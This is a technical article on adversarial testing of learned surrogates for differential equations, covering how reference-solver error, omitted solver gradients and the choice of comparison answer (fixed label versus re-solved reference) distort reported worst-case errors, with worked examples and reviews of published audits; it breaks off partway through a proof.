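# Adversarial testing of learned scientific models: approximate references, omitted gradients and what to report

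## Learned surrogates, reference solvers and worst-case error

In scientific computing, a surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow calculation. That calculation often solves a partial differential equation, which relates how a quantity such as temperature or velocity changes over time to how it varies in space. Schwab, Westermann and Zech (2026) point out in *Operator Surrogates* that such equations rarely have explicit solutions, so prediction depends on numerical approximation. They add that newer uses, such as combining models with measurements or studying uncertain inputs, need many solutions, where older uses needed a single good one. A learned surrogate is a model, usually a neural network, fitted to solved examples. Once trained, it returns an answer almost instantly.

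Adversarial testing measures how wrong such a model can become when its input changes slightly. An optimiser, called an attack in the literature, searches for the small change that makes the model least accurate, and the tester reports the error at that input. The method comes from image recognition, where slightly altering a photograph of a cat does not change the correct label. Slightly altering the initial state of a fluid does change the later flow, so the tester needs a new correct answer for every altered input, and usually only an approximate solver can supply one. The reported error therefore depends on both how well the attack searched and how accurate the solver was, and these affect it in different ways.

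### The surrogate, the true solution and the reference

The Navier–Stokes equations govern the motion of fluids. Given a thin layer of fluid's vorticity field, which records how fast the fluid is spinning at each point of a grid, they determine what the field will be some time later. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, trained a network to predict the later field from the earlier one. On a 256 by 256 grid, it took 0.005 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for the conventional solver they compared it with. Those timings are now old, but speed is still the attraction of such surrogates. More recently, Gai, Iglesias and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operator Surrogates for Landweber Iteration in Solving Inverse Problems*, put a surrogate inside an algorithm that recovers an unknown coefficient from measurements, where it replaces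 a long series of solves and their derivatives.

Three quantities need separate names. For an input x:

- F(x) is the surrogate's prediction.
- T(x) is the true solution, the exact answer of the stated equations. In most cases nobody can compute it.
- R(x) is the reference, the computed answer that stands in for T(x), most often the output of a numerical solver.

The reference error is ‖R(x) − T(x)‖. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the difference between two fields as a single number. For example, the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all grid points.

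In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun (2026) tests surrogates of this kind. The Navier–Stokes reference solver typically uses a 256 by 256 grid and takes 4,000 small steps to reach the final time. A finer grid or a shorter step would give a slightly different R(x), and this is one of several ways a reference can differ from the true solution. Sun has no symbol for the true solution T because the paper treats the solver as ground truth. Keeping T and R separate takes little effort and is necessary for describing how solver error affects a result.

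### Clean error and worst-case error

The surrogate's true error at x is E(x) = ‖F(x) − T(x)‖. Its value at the unperturbed input x₀ is the clean error. Published accuracy figures are usually averages of clean error over test inputs, with R in place of T. Li and colleagues report an error below 1% for a fairly viscous fluid and an error of 8% for one ten times less viscous.

A model can do well on average and still fail badly at inputs that the test set happens to miss. Li and colleagues define the training goal as an average too, the expected discrepancy over randomly drawn inputs. In approximation theory, Schwab and colleagues distinguish theorems that bound a surrogate's error uniformly over a whole set of inputs from theorems that bound only its average over a distribution.

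Running more random tests is a poor way to find rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure. They offer this as a reason to run attacks even where no human adversary exists. Used this way, an attack is a measurement tool, a directed search that can find in a few dozen steps what random sampling would almost never hit.

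The tester has to limit how far the input may move for the measurement to be definite. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) assign each data point a set of allowed perturbations. This set is usually a ball around x₀ whose radius ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest change the test allows. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm and units. For example, changing every value on a 256 by 256 grid by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in the maximum norm, which measures the largest single change, and 2.56 in the Euclidean norm.

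The worst-case error is then the largest true error anywhere within the budget:

W = max E(x₀ + δ), over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A robustness test tries to find the worst-case error, W, which can be far larger than the clean error. For one Navier–Stokes input that Sun displays, an attack raised the discrepancy between surrogate and solver from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. This result doesn't show whether 263.9 is close to W. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact maximum is usually intractable, so testers must approximate it. Almost all of them do so by following gradients.

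### Gradients and adjoints

The gradient of a quantity is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input value. It points in the direction in which the quantity rises fastest, and its length gives the rate of rise. For half the squared discrepancy between surrogate and reference, ½‖F(x) − R(x)‖², Sun derives the gradient

(J_F − J_R)ᵀ (F(x) − R(x)),

where J_F and J_R are the Jacobians of the surrogate and the solver, tables that hold the derivative of every output value with respect to every input value, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The formula contains the difference of the two Jacobians. A surrogate that reacts strongly to its input does no harm if the solver reacts in the same way. What counts is where their reactions differ, and accurate predictions do not rule such differences out. Gai and colleagues make a related distinction in their own setting: error in a surrogate's values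 and error in its derivatives do separate damage, and a surrogate with good values may still have bad derivatives.

Every neural-network library computes the surrogate's part of the gradient, but the solver's part looks impractical to compute. The obvious method is to raise and then lower each input value slightly, rerunning the solver each time. Sun calculates that this takes 131,072 solves for one gradient on a 256 by 256 grid.

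An adjoint computation avoids this by finding the derivative of one scalar with respect to all of a solver's inputs together. If the solver advances the fluid step by step, a rule Φ turns each state zₙ into the next state zₙ₊₁. The adjoint computation runs the solver forward once and stores the states. It then differentiates the scalar (here, half the squared discrepancy) with respect to the final state, which gives a vector with one entry per grid point. Working backwards, it multiplies this vector at each step by the transposed Jacobian of Φ at zₙ, which turns sensitivity to zₙ₊₁ into sensitivity to zₙ. At the initial state, the vector holds the derivative with respect to every initial value. The saving comes from not having to build the solver's full Jacobian.

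The computation needed for a gradient hardly depends on the number of inputs. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) states the general theorem that computing a function's value and entire gradient together takes at most a constant multiple of the computation for the function alone, where the constant depends only on which elementary operations the program may use. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts that multiple below 6, and typically between 2 and 3. For fluid simulations, *Using Gradient to Boost the Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that solving the adjoint takes about as much computation as one more simulation.

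*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with differentiating through a numerical solver. The backward sweep needs the intermediate states of the forward run, so the program must store or recompute them. The approximation error of a numerical solution can also pass into its gradient. Many tests leave out the solver's part of the gradient, either because it takes too much computation or because the solver's code doesn't provide derivatives.

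### Projected gradient ascent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In a test, it uses gradient ascent to maximise a search objective, which is some computable measure of how wrong the model is. It is called descent because the method is customarily written as minimising a negative loss.

1. Pick a starting perturbation δ inside the budget, usually at random.
2. Evaluate the search objective at x₀ + δ and compute its gradient g there.
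3. Take a step uphill, from δ to δ + αg, where α is a step size the tester chooses.
4. If the new point lies outside the budget, project it: replace it with the nearest point inside. For a Euclidean budget this means shrinking the perturbation until its length is ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times. Then restart from other random points and keep the worst input found.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the update in the form above in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Mądry and colleagues use only the signs of the gradient's entries, which suits a budget that limits the change to each input value separately. Sun ran 50 steps per input for Navier–Stokes.

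The input x̂ that the attack finds lies within the budget, so the largest true error within the budget is at least E(x̂). This lower bound holds however well or badly the attack searches. The largest error may be greater than E(x̂), because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere.

The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conclude that PGD is about as good as any method that uses only gradients, but they concede that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Uesato and colleagues, however, report that an image classifier with a published defence kept 75% accuracy under the defence's original evaluation but fell below 10% under a stronger search.

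Neither result necessarily holds for a fluid solver. Sun compared several update rules, and one that jumps straight to the edge of the budget did well on Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of flow, but did much worse than a more gradual rule on Navier–Stokes. Sun interprets this to mean that the region of large error is much narrower and sharper for Navier–Stokes. If so, a tester who reuses settings from an easier problem could miss most of that region.

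### From the reported value to the worst case

Suppose the attack has stopped at x̂. The tester now computes a scoring objective there and publishes the result. Call that reported value V. Adding and subtracting the true error at x̂ gives an identity:

W = V + [W − E(x̂)] + [E(x̂) − V].

The worst-case error equals the reported value, plus the search gap, plus the true error at the found input minus the reported value.

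The search gap, W − E(x̂), is the part of the worst-case error that the attack failed to find. It is never negative, because no input within the budget has a true error above W. Uesato and colleagues defined the same difference for image classifiers, averaged over the data, and called it obscurity.

The last bracket concerns scoring, and it can have either sign. If the tester scores against the reference at the found input, then V = ‖F(x̂) − R(x̂)‖, while the true error is E(x̂) = ‖F(x̂) − T(x̂)‖. By the triangle inequality these two distances differ by at most ‖R(x̂) − T(x̂)‖, the reference error at x̂. Hence

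W ≥ V − (reference error at x̂).

A reported value of 5.0 with a reference error of at most 0.5 therefore shows that the worst-case error is at least 4.5. It doesn't give an upper bound, because we don't know how far the search fell short of the true maximum. An upper bound would require a proof that covers every input within the budget.

The identity requires all the distances to use the same norm and, if the tester reports relative errors, the same divisor. It also requires scoring against the reference at x̂ itself. A tester who scores against the solution for the original input, or against some stand-in, can be off by much more than the reference error. The identity also holds for averages over many test inputs, provided the tester averages the reference error too.

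Faults in the search, such as a rough gradient, too few steps or an ill-chosen objective, can only lead the attack to an input whose true error is smaller than the worst case, which makes the surrogate look better than it is. Approximation in the scoring can move the reported error in either direction. Suppose the surrogate predicts 10 where the true solution is 8, a true error of 2. A reference of 7 gives a reported error of 3, and a reference of 9 gives 1. If the same solver guides the search and does the scoring, its faults affect both. A tester can also search with a crude solver and score with a good one, and the result is still a lower bound on the worst-case error once the good solver's own error is allowed for.

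### An example with two inputs

A case small enough to check by hand makes these quantities concrete. The model has two inputs and one output. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the two inputs, and measure the output from the true solution at the original input. Both surrogate and solver are linear:

F = 0.1 + 10δ₁ + δ₂

R = 10δ₁ − δ₂

We assume the solver is exact, so R = T and the reference error is zero. The surrogate's gradient is (10, 1) and the solver's is (10, −1). The clean error is 0.1. The perturbation budget is 1 in the Euclidean norm, so the allowed perturbations fill a disc of radius 1.

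Both react strongly to δ₁, and by the same amount. The surrogate has learned that dependence perfectly. To δ₂ they react weakly and in opposite directions. Subtracting one from the other leaves

F − T = 0.1 + 2δ₂,

whose gradient is (0, 2). Spending the whole budget on δ₁ moves the surrogate's output from 0.1 to 10.1 and the true solution from 0 to 10, and the error stays at 0.1. Spending it all on δ₂ moves the surrogate only to 1.1, but the true solution goes to −1. The error there is 2.1. No point of the disc does worse, so the worst-case error is 2.1, which is 21 times the clean error.

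PGD on half the squared error finds this in two steps. With a step size of 1, it starts at (0, 0), where the error is 0.1 and the gradient of the objective is (0, 0.2). The first step moves the perturbation to (0, 0.2), where the error is 0.5 and the gradient is (0, 1). The second step goes to (0, 1.2), outside the disc, and the projection returns it to (0, 1), where the attack reports an error of 2.1.

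A run from a different starting point can miss the largest error. Where δ₂ is below −0.05, the surrogate's output is already below the true solution, so the error grows fastest as δ₂ decreases. A run that starts there ends at (0, −1), a local maximum with an error of 1.9. Slightly less than half of the disc leads to this point. The search gap is then 0.2 and the scoring contributes nothing, so the identity becomes 2.1 = 1.9 + 0.2 + 0.

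## Which answer the model is compared with when the input changes

Every run in the two-input example compared the surrogate with the solver at the perturbed input. Many published tests use a different comparison, because solving again for each altered input takes too long or because the method was taken unchanged from image recognition. Some measure how far the surrogate's output moves, while others compare the new output with the reference answer for the original input. On a sensitive physical system, either measure can be very large even when the surrogate has made almost no error.

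### Three objectives

Sun distinguishes three quantities that an attack can maximise:

- The output-change objective, ‖F(x₀ + δ) − F(x₀)‖, is the distance between the surrogate's outputs before and after the perturbation. It involves no reference.
- The fixed-label objective, ‖F(x₀ + δ) − R(x₀)‖, is the distance between the new output and the reference for the original input. The tester solves the equations once, or takes the answer from the test set.
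- The solver-referenced objective, ‖F(x₀ + δ) − R(x₀ + δ)‖, uses the reference for the perturbed input, so every new input needs a new solve.

Adesoji and Chen (2022) had already written their objective in the solver-referenced form in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*. For two of their three systems, though, they used the answer to a similar input instead of solving again for the changed input.

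Research on classification drew the same distinctions earlier. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes three definitions of a successful attack found in the literature. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, h the classifier's label and c the true label. An attack succeeds under the prediction-change definition if h(x′) ≠ h(x), under the corrupted-instance definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x), and under the error-region definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x′). These match the output-change, fixed-label and solver-referenced objectives, respectively. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody recommend the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong at the altered input.

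The three definitions agree under two assumptions. The first, "truth proximity", is that nearby inputs share a true label, and it alone makes corrupted-instance and error-region attacks equivalent. The second, "initial correctness", is that the classifier labels the original inputs correctly. Photographs usually satisfy truth proximity, so image researchers rarely had to choose between the definitions.

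A surrogate's output is a continuous quantity, so what matters is how far apart the objectives can be. Suppose the solver is exact. Then, at the input x̂ that the attack finds,

F(x̂) − T(x₀) = [F(x̂) − T(x̂)] + [T(x̂) − T(x₀)].

The fixed-label objective measures the left side. On the right, the first bracket is the surrogate's error and the second is the change in the true solution. By the triangle inequality, the fixed-label value can be above or below the true error by as much as the size of that change. The output-change value can differ from the true error by that amount plus the clean error.

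### The perfect-surrogate test

Sun's check for any objective is to apply it to a surrogate that agrees exactly with the solver everywhere in the budget. The solver-referenced objective is then zero, while the output-change and fixed-label objectives are equal and measure the change in the solver's own answer, which may be large. Diochnos and colleagues made the same point about a classifier that is always right. No attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition, yet it can count as highly vulnerable under the other definitions.

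In the two-input example the solver's output is 10δ₁ − δ₂. A perfect copy of it would score √101, or about 10.05, on both the output-change and the fixed-label objective, simply because the solution depends strongly on δ₁. The imperfect surrogate, 0.1 + 10δ₁ + δ₂, gets almost the same scores:

| Objective | Definition in classification | Largest value in the budget | True error at that input |
|---|---|---|---|
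| Output change | Prediction change | 10.05 | 0.30 or 0.10 |
| Fixed label | Corrupted instance | 10.15 | 0.30 |
| Solver-referenced | Error region | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The fixed-label attack uses nearly its whole budget on δ₁, the dependence that the surrogate has learned perfectly. It ends near (0.995, 0.0995) and returns an error of 10.15, almost five times the true maximum of 2.1, although the true error at that point is only 0.30. The identity from the previous section gives 2.1 = 10.15 + 1.80 − 9.85, where 1.80 is the part of the worst-case error that the search missed and 9.85 is the error that the scoring wrongly added. The output-change objective has two equal maxima, one at the same point and one at its mirror image on the other side of the disc, where the true error is 0.10.

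Fixed labels can also hide errors. At the true worst point, (0, 1), the surrogate's output is 1.1 and the solver's is −1, so comparing the surrogate with a fixed label of 0 gives an error of 1.1, when the true error is 2.1. The extreme case is a surrogate that always returns 0. Its output change and fixed-label error are zero for every input within the budget, but its true error reaches 10.05.

Diochnos and colleagues found a similar reversal in a setting where they could derive the numbers. Their classifiers check whether every bit in some list equals 1. Suppose the true rule lists 2 bits and the learned rule lists 20. On random inputs, changing the learned rule's output takes about 10 bit flips on average, so the rule looks robust under the prediction-change definition. But their formulas show that 3 flips are always enough to make it wrong.

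Measures of the surrogate's sensitivity also fail the perfect-surrogate test. Sun notes that StablePDENet, a method for training stable surrogates, uses the spectral norm of the surrogate's Jacobian as a diagnostic. This norm is the largest factor by which the surrogate can magnify a tiny perturbation. In the two-input example, it is 10.05 for both the surrogate and the exact solver.

### When the old answer is good enough

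The case for keeping the old answer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The perturbation is small.
2. A small change in the input changes the true solution only a little.
3. That change is negligible beside the error that the test finds.
4. So the answer for the original input can stand in for the answer at the perturbed one.

Earlier attacks on regression and forecasting models compared the model's output on the changed input with the answer for the original input. Sun explains that the designers of these attacks accepted that the true answer should change with the input, but had no way to generate the new one. A numerical solver can compute it, though the solver takes time to run.

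The first premise holds by construction, at least in the norm the tester chose. The second is a claim about the equations, and problems that satisfy it are called well-conditioned. If the true solution moves by at most L times the size of the perturbation, then a perturbation within the budget ε moves it by at most Lε. The third premise depends on how Lε compares with the test result. Suppose an attack pushes the surrogate's output 5.0 away from the old answer. If Lε is 0.1, the true error is at least 4.9, and solving the equations again for the perturbed input would hardly change the conclusion. If Lε is 6, the surrogate could have no error.

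The argument holds when the equation strongly damps the perturbation. The heat equation, for example, multiplies a ripple with k waves across a domain of length 2π by exp(−κk²t), where κ is the conductivity and t the elapsed time. With κt = 0.01, about 2% of a ripple with 20 waves survives, so the old answer is an excellent label. But 99% of a ripple with a single wave survives, so the true solution changes by nearly as much as the input did. Both perturbations can be the same size, so the size limit on perturbations does not by itself determine whether a fixed label is safe.

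In a chaotic system, the old answer becomes a worse label as the forecast gets longer. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of fully resolved simulations of three-dimensional turbulence from starting states that differed by 0.1%. The difference grew by a factor of e every 1.15 turnover times (a turnover time is roughly how long the largest eddies take to go round once). At that rate it reaches about 8% after five turnover times. For one starting state, the correlation between the two flows stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times and was below 0.5 after ten. For a 0.1% change, then, the old answer is a reasonable label for a forecast of one turnover time and nearly worthless for a forecast of ten. Even a fresh solve is a doubtful reference at ten turnover times, and Dai and colleagues judge long forecasts by their statistics instead. The kind of perturbation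 also matters, even over a single short step. The flow removes most of any fine-grained noise but leaves a deviation shaped like a surrogate's own error almost intact.

An attack is also more likely than random noise to violate the second premise, because its direction is chosen to change the model's output. If the surrogate is accurate, the direction in which its output changes fastest is often the direction in which the true solution changes fastest. A fixed-label attack therefore tends to find inputs where the original label is furthest from the true solution. A check with random perturbations can miss this, because a damped system suppresses most of them, so the label may barely change in the check but change a great deal under the attack's perturbation.

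Training a surrogate on perturbed inputs without updating the answers can teach it to ignore input changes that should affect its output. Sun trained two surrogates for Burgers' equation on randomly perturbed inputs. They differed only in their targets, which were the solver's answers at the perturbed inputs for the first and at the original inputs for the second. A later attack raised the loss by 0.0080 on the first surrogate and 0.0428 on the second, compared with 0.0092 on the original surrogate before either kind of extra training.

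### Searching with one objective and scoring with another

Search and scoring are separate steps, so a tester can search with a fixed label, then run the solver once on each input found and score the model against the new answer. The result is still a lower bound on the worst-case error, after allowing for reference error. This adds one solve per test input, whereas a solver-referenced search needs at least one per step. If the perturbed inputs from a published fixed-label test were saved, they can still be scored properly with modest computation.

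A cheap search may miss most of the error, however. Sun measured how much by running attacks with each objective and scoring all of them in the same way, as the discrepancy between surrogate and solver at the perturbed input. The surrogates were Fourier neural operators, the type of network that Li and colleagues introduced. Besides Burgers' equation and Navier–Stokes, Sun used Darcy flow, which describes the steady seepage of a fluid through porous material. Its input is a map of the material with one of two values at each point, and the budget is the number of points whose value the attack may flip. The figures are means over 50 inputs for Burgers and 20 for each of the others:

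| System and budget | Search by output change | Search by fixed label | Solver-referenced search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 flips | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 flips | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

The three systems have different units and budgets, so errors can be compared only within a system. At the largest budgets, the solver-referenced search found about 8 times the error that the fixed-label search found for Burgers, 2.5 times for Darcy and 3.7 times for Navier–Stokes. These differences come entirely from the search, since the scoring is the same for both.

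In the Burgers rows, the error from the fixed-label search fell from 0.102 to 0.091 as the budget grew eightfold. The true worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. At a budget of 1, the inputs the fixed-label search found were, on average, less harmful than those the solver-referenced search found with an eighth of that budget. A tester who had only the fixed-label figures would see an error near 0.1 at every budget and might well call the surrogate robust.

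Sun's analysis of the gradients suggests why. Close to the original input, the gradient of half the squared output change is approximately J_FᵀJ_F δ, where J_F is the surrogate's Jacobian. This is zero at δ = 0, so the attack has to start from a small non-zero perturbation. Applying J_FᵀJ_F repeatedly turns any starting perturbation towards the direction that the surrogate magnifies most. Sun found that the surrogate and solver can share these dominant directions, and that the directions in which they disagree are often more oscillatory. The perturbations from the solver-referenced search were visibly finer-grained for both Burgers and Navier–Stokes. In the two-input example, the surrogate and solver share the direction δ₁ but disagree along δ₂.

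That explanation holds only if the surrogate has learned the solver's dominant response, and not every surrogate has. Dai and colleagues found that the direction in which a turbulence surrogate amplifies perturbations most was nearly perpendicular to the corresponding direction for the simulated flow, with the cosine of the angle between them never exceeding 0.004 in absolute value. In such cases, an attack on the surrogate alone can expose the surrogate's own faults. They used such attacks to choose training inputs and ran the solver only afterwards, once per input, to supply the correct answer. Their search objectives targeted particular failures, such as a prediction that stops changing from step to step. A model they trained further on these inputs ran for 76 steps before failing, compared with 45 for a model trained on inputs from a search that maximised the one-step error against the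 solver. This comparison measures how useful the inputs are for training, and a useful input need not be the worst one in the budget.

Sun's results strongly favour the solver-referenced search for measuring worst-case error, with some exceptions. It found the largest error on all 50 Burgers inputs at every budget, on 14 to 20 of the 20 Darcy inputs depending on the budget, and on 18 of the 20 Navier–Stokes inputs at the largest budget. The size of the advantage also varies widely between inputs. For Burgers at a budget of 1, the error has a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.62. For Darcy flow, Sun also tried a fourth search objective, the degree to which the predicted field violates the governing equation. The error found with this objective stayed near 0.025 at every budget, lower than with any other objective. All the solver-referenced figures here use the full gradient, not the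 stop-gradient attack, which recomputes the solver's answer but omits its derivative.

### Steering a weather forecast

Some attacks on learned weather models instead aim to push the forecast towards an outcome chosen in advance. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, using data from ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. Their attack minimises the distance between the forecast and a target. In the first experiment, the target for the 24-hour forecast was the weather at 120 hours, and they did not limit the size of the perturbation. The perturbed temperature forecast was closer to the target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours. The researchers conclude that such models are not robust to arbitrary perturbations.

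A perfect forecast model would also fail this experiment. An attack without a perturbation budget can replace the initial state with the one that the atmosphere will reach at hour 96, and the model's 24-hour forecast is then the weather at hour 120. In further experiments, Arif and colleagues confine the perturbation to one variable or one region and penalise unrealistic fields, which makes any model harder to steer. The attacker still chooses the target, however, so the distance between the target and the forecast does not measure the surrogate's error at the altered state.

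The study's directed perturbation moves FourCastNet's forecast a long way, whereas its developers had found that forecasts from randomly perturbed starting states stay close, on average, to the unperturbed forecast. But a physics-based numerical weather model also responds more to some directions than to others. Running one from the same altered states would show whether its forecast moves less than FourCastNet's.

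Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, test a longer chain, in which GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network, produces a ten-day forecast and a separate rule-based program finds the tracks of tropical cyclones in it. An attack succeeds if the program's output matches a track that the attacker chose. The attack starts from the track in GraphCast's original forecast, and the storm's observed path is not used to measure success. In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues alter the forecast after GraphCast has produced it, so those results show how sensitive the tracking program is to its input, not how accurate GraphCast is. The study also includes attacks on GraphCast's input, which do involve the forecasting network, but success still means reaching the chosen track.

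It is legitimate to measure how easily bad data can change a model's output, and a fixed label is correct for that purpose. When someone falsifies a thermometer reading, the weather stays the same, so the forecast should still be compared with the right one for the true state of the atmosphere. Diochnos and colleagues chose the name "corrupted instance" for this situation, in which the model sees a damaged input and the user wants the answer for the undamaged one.

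A test that reports only the distance from the original truth does not show how much of the error comes from the learned surrogate. Suppose a falsified reading makes the surrogate's forecast 6 degrees too high at some location, and a numerical model run from the same falsified state is 5 degrees too high. Replacing the surrogate with the numerical model would remove only 1 degree of the error, while better quality control of the data could remove all of it. If the numerical model were only half a degree off, the test would report the same 6-degree error, but most of it would come from the surrogate.

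### Two audits of several systems

Studies of scientific surrogates now cover many systems, including the diffusion-based weather model attacked in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) and the nuclear reactor surrogates in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026). Two 2026 audits each compare several systems and reach broad conclusions about fragility, so it matters which answers they checked the models against after changing the inputs.

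Chen, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics*, audited two types of network on three two-dimensional flows. According to Dai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found the surrogates fragile. They also pointed out that a perturbed input has a different solution, so a valid training label needs a new simulation, and they judged ordinary adversarial training impractical for that reason. Dai and colleagues do not mention whether the audit measured error against new simulations. If it did, the fragility is real surrogate error, but if it used the original solutions, some of the fragility may be the flow's own sensitivity to the perturbation.

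*Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that small structured perturbations destabilise predictions in climate modelling, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force between quarks) and wireless communication. It also reports that the pattern of failure varies from field to field. An earlier preprint, *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), describes the individual tests in the same five fields. Each test changes the input by a single step along the signs of the loss gradient and compares the effect with that of random noise of the same size. The tests differ in which answer counts as correct.

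The chemistry test is the most informative about surrogate error. The network predicts the energy of a methane molecule and the forces on its atoms from the atoms' positions. The team shifted the positions by about 1% and, noting that this also changes the true energy and forces, reran VASP, a standard quantum-chemistry program, at the new positions. The network's errors still grew severely, especially under the gradient-based perturbation. A perfect surrogate would pass this test, so these errors, measured against VASP, are due to the network. However, the network was trained on only 160 configurations, and one trained on more might do better.

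For weather, the team altered FourCastNet's input by about 5% at every step of the forecast, not only at the start, and measured the error against the unperturbed record. The gradient-based perturbation raised the error more than random noise did. However, a perfect model given the same altered fields would also drift away from the record, and the test did not measure how far.

In the fluid-dynamics test, a network predicts the pressure at points on the surface of an aircraft wing section. The team moved these points by 3% and compared the predictions with a reference solution for the original points. The error was generally below 10% with random shifts and almost always above 10% with gradient-based ones, reaching 20% in some cases. The team did not change the shape of the wing or the flow conditions, because small changes to those can alter the real flow considerably. This only partly addresses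 the second premise of the argument for fixed labels, because pressure also varies from point to point. Keeping the shape and flow conditions fixed also kept the flow field fixed, so the team could have used a better reference by reading the correct pressure at each moved point from the solution already computed, except where a point had moved inside the wing.

In the quark test, the model predicts a pressure from a single temperature. Zhang and colleagues compare the prediction with the "true pressure" but do not say whether this is the pressure at the original or the shifted temperature. Their advice to keep shifts small, so that inputs stay within the range of the available data, suggests they mean the shifted temperature. The choice matters because pressure rises with temperature, so even a perfect model would show an error if its prediction at the shifted temperature were compared with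 the pressure at the original one.

In the wireless test, a network predicts which of 16 antenna beams is best from a few signal measurements. There is no reference solution, so the score is the resulting data rate. Interference of about 5% cut the rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second, no better than a conventional method. The interference corrupts the measurements but doesn't change which beam is best, so the original answer is still the right standard, as it is when a thermometer reading is falsified.

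All five tests support the narrower finding that directed perturbations usually do more harm than random ones of the same size. There are exceptions, such as one temperature in the quark test at which random noise did more damage. If the published study kept the preprint's conventions, its conclusion that failure patterns are specific to each field needs some caution. Part of the variation between fields may arise because one model was compared with a recomputed answer, another with an old one, and a third with none.

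## Numerical and modelling error in the reference solution

Rerunning the solver at the perturbed input, as Zhang and colleagues did for methane, avoids outdated labels. But the new answer still approximates the true solution, and its error can raise or lower the reported result. The size of this effect depends on the reference error at the inputs the attack visits, which can be much larger than at ordinary test inputs.

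### Where reference error comes from

A numerical solver stores a field at a limited number of points and advances it in steps of limited size, so its answer depends on the grid and the time step. In *PINNeval*, von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) estimated the resulting error for nine benchmark problems. Each of their networks learns the solution of one fixed problem instead of a map from inputs to solutions, but their references come from the same kinds of solver. For Burgers' equation, the commonly used reference is accurate only to about 1 part in 100,000. Their best network had an error more than a hundred times smaller, which could not have been measured with that reference, so they computed a finer one. For the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which heavy fluid sinks through light fluid, they used an existing reference with an estimated error of 0.0045. Two of their networks scored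 0.0088 and 0.0086 against it, a difference too small to establish which is better with that reference.

Iterative tolerance is another source of error. Many solvers correct their answer repeatedly at each step and stop when the corrections become small or after a fixed number of rounds. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) deliberately stopped this process early in a solver for Burgers' equation, which made the shocks (steep fronts in the flow) travel at the wrong speed.

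Some references leave out part of the physics. Aircraft simulations, for example, often solve averaged equations in which a turbulence model stands in for the small eddies. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) separates the grid error, which tends to zero as the grid is refined, from the uncertainty due to the turbulence model, which remains. Diskin, Thomas and colleagues (2015) compared three widely used codes with the same turbulence model on successively finer grids around a wing section, and the codes appeared to converge to the same limit. This is good evidence about the solution of the averaged equations, but not about how well those equations describe real airflow. Missing physics counts as reference error only if the true solution T means the real flow, and grid refinement will not reveal that error.

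Reference energies and forces for molecules usually come from density functional theory (DFT), which makes the quantum mechanics of electrons tractable by working with their density. DFT approximates the full quantum problem, and the software settings add numerical error. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, measured only the numerical error. They recomputed the forces for 1,000 structures from each of four published datasets, using the same form of DFT but stricter settings. The root-mean-square difference ranged from 1.7 meV/Å for the SPICE dataset to 33.2 meV/Å for ANI-1x. The best general-purpose learned models have force errors of about 10 meV/Å, so the numerical error in some datasets exceeds the model error that testers want to measure.

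For weather models, the reference is usually an analysis such as ERA5, which combines observations with short forecasts from a numerical model. Where observations are sparse, the analysis depends more on the numerical model and contains more of its error. ERA5 also covers only weather that happened, so a tester who perturbs the initial state needs a numerical forecast as the reference, and that forecast has its own errors.

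### A bound over the whole budget

Let ρ(x) = ‖R(x) − T(x)‖ be the reference error at x, and let ρ_max be its largest value anywhere in the budget. Let M be the largest measured error in the budget, the maximum of ‖F(x) − R(x)‖, and let W be the worst-case error. Then

|M − W| ≤ ρ_max.

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice:

1. At every input in the budget, ‖F(x) − R(x)‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − T(x)‖ + ρ(x) ≤ W + ρ_max. This includes the input where the left side is largest, so M ≤ W + ρ_max.
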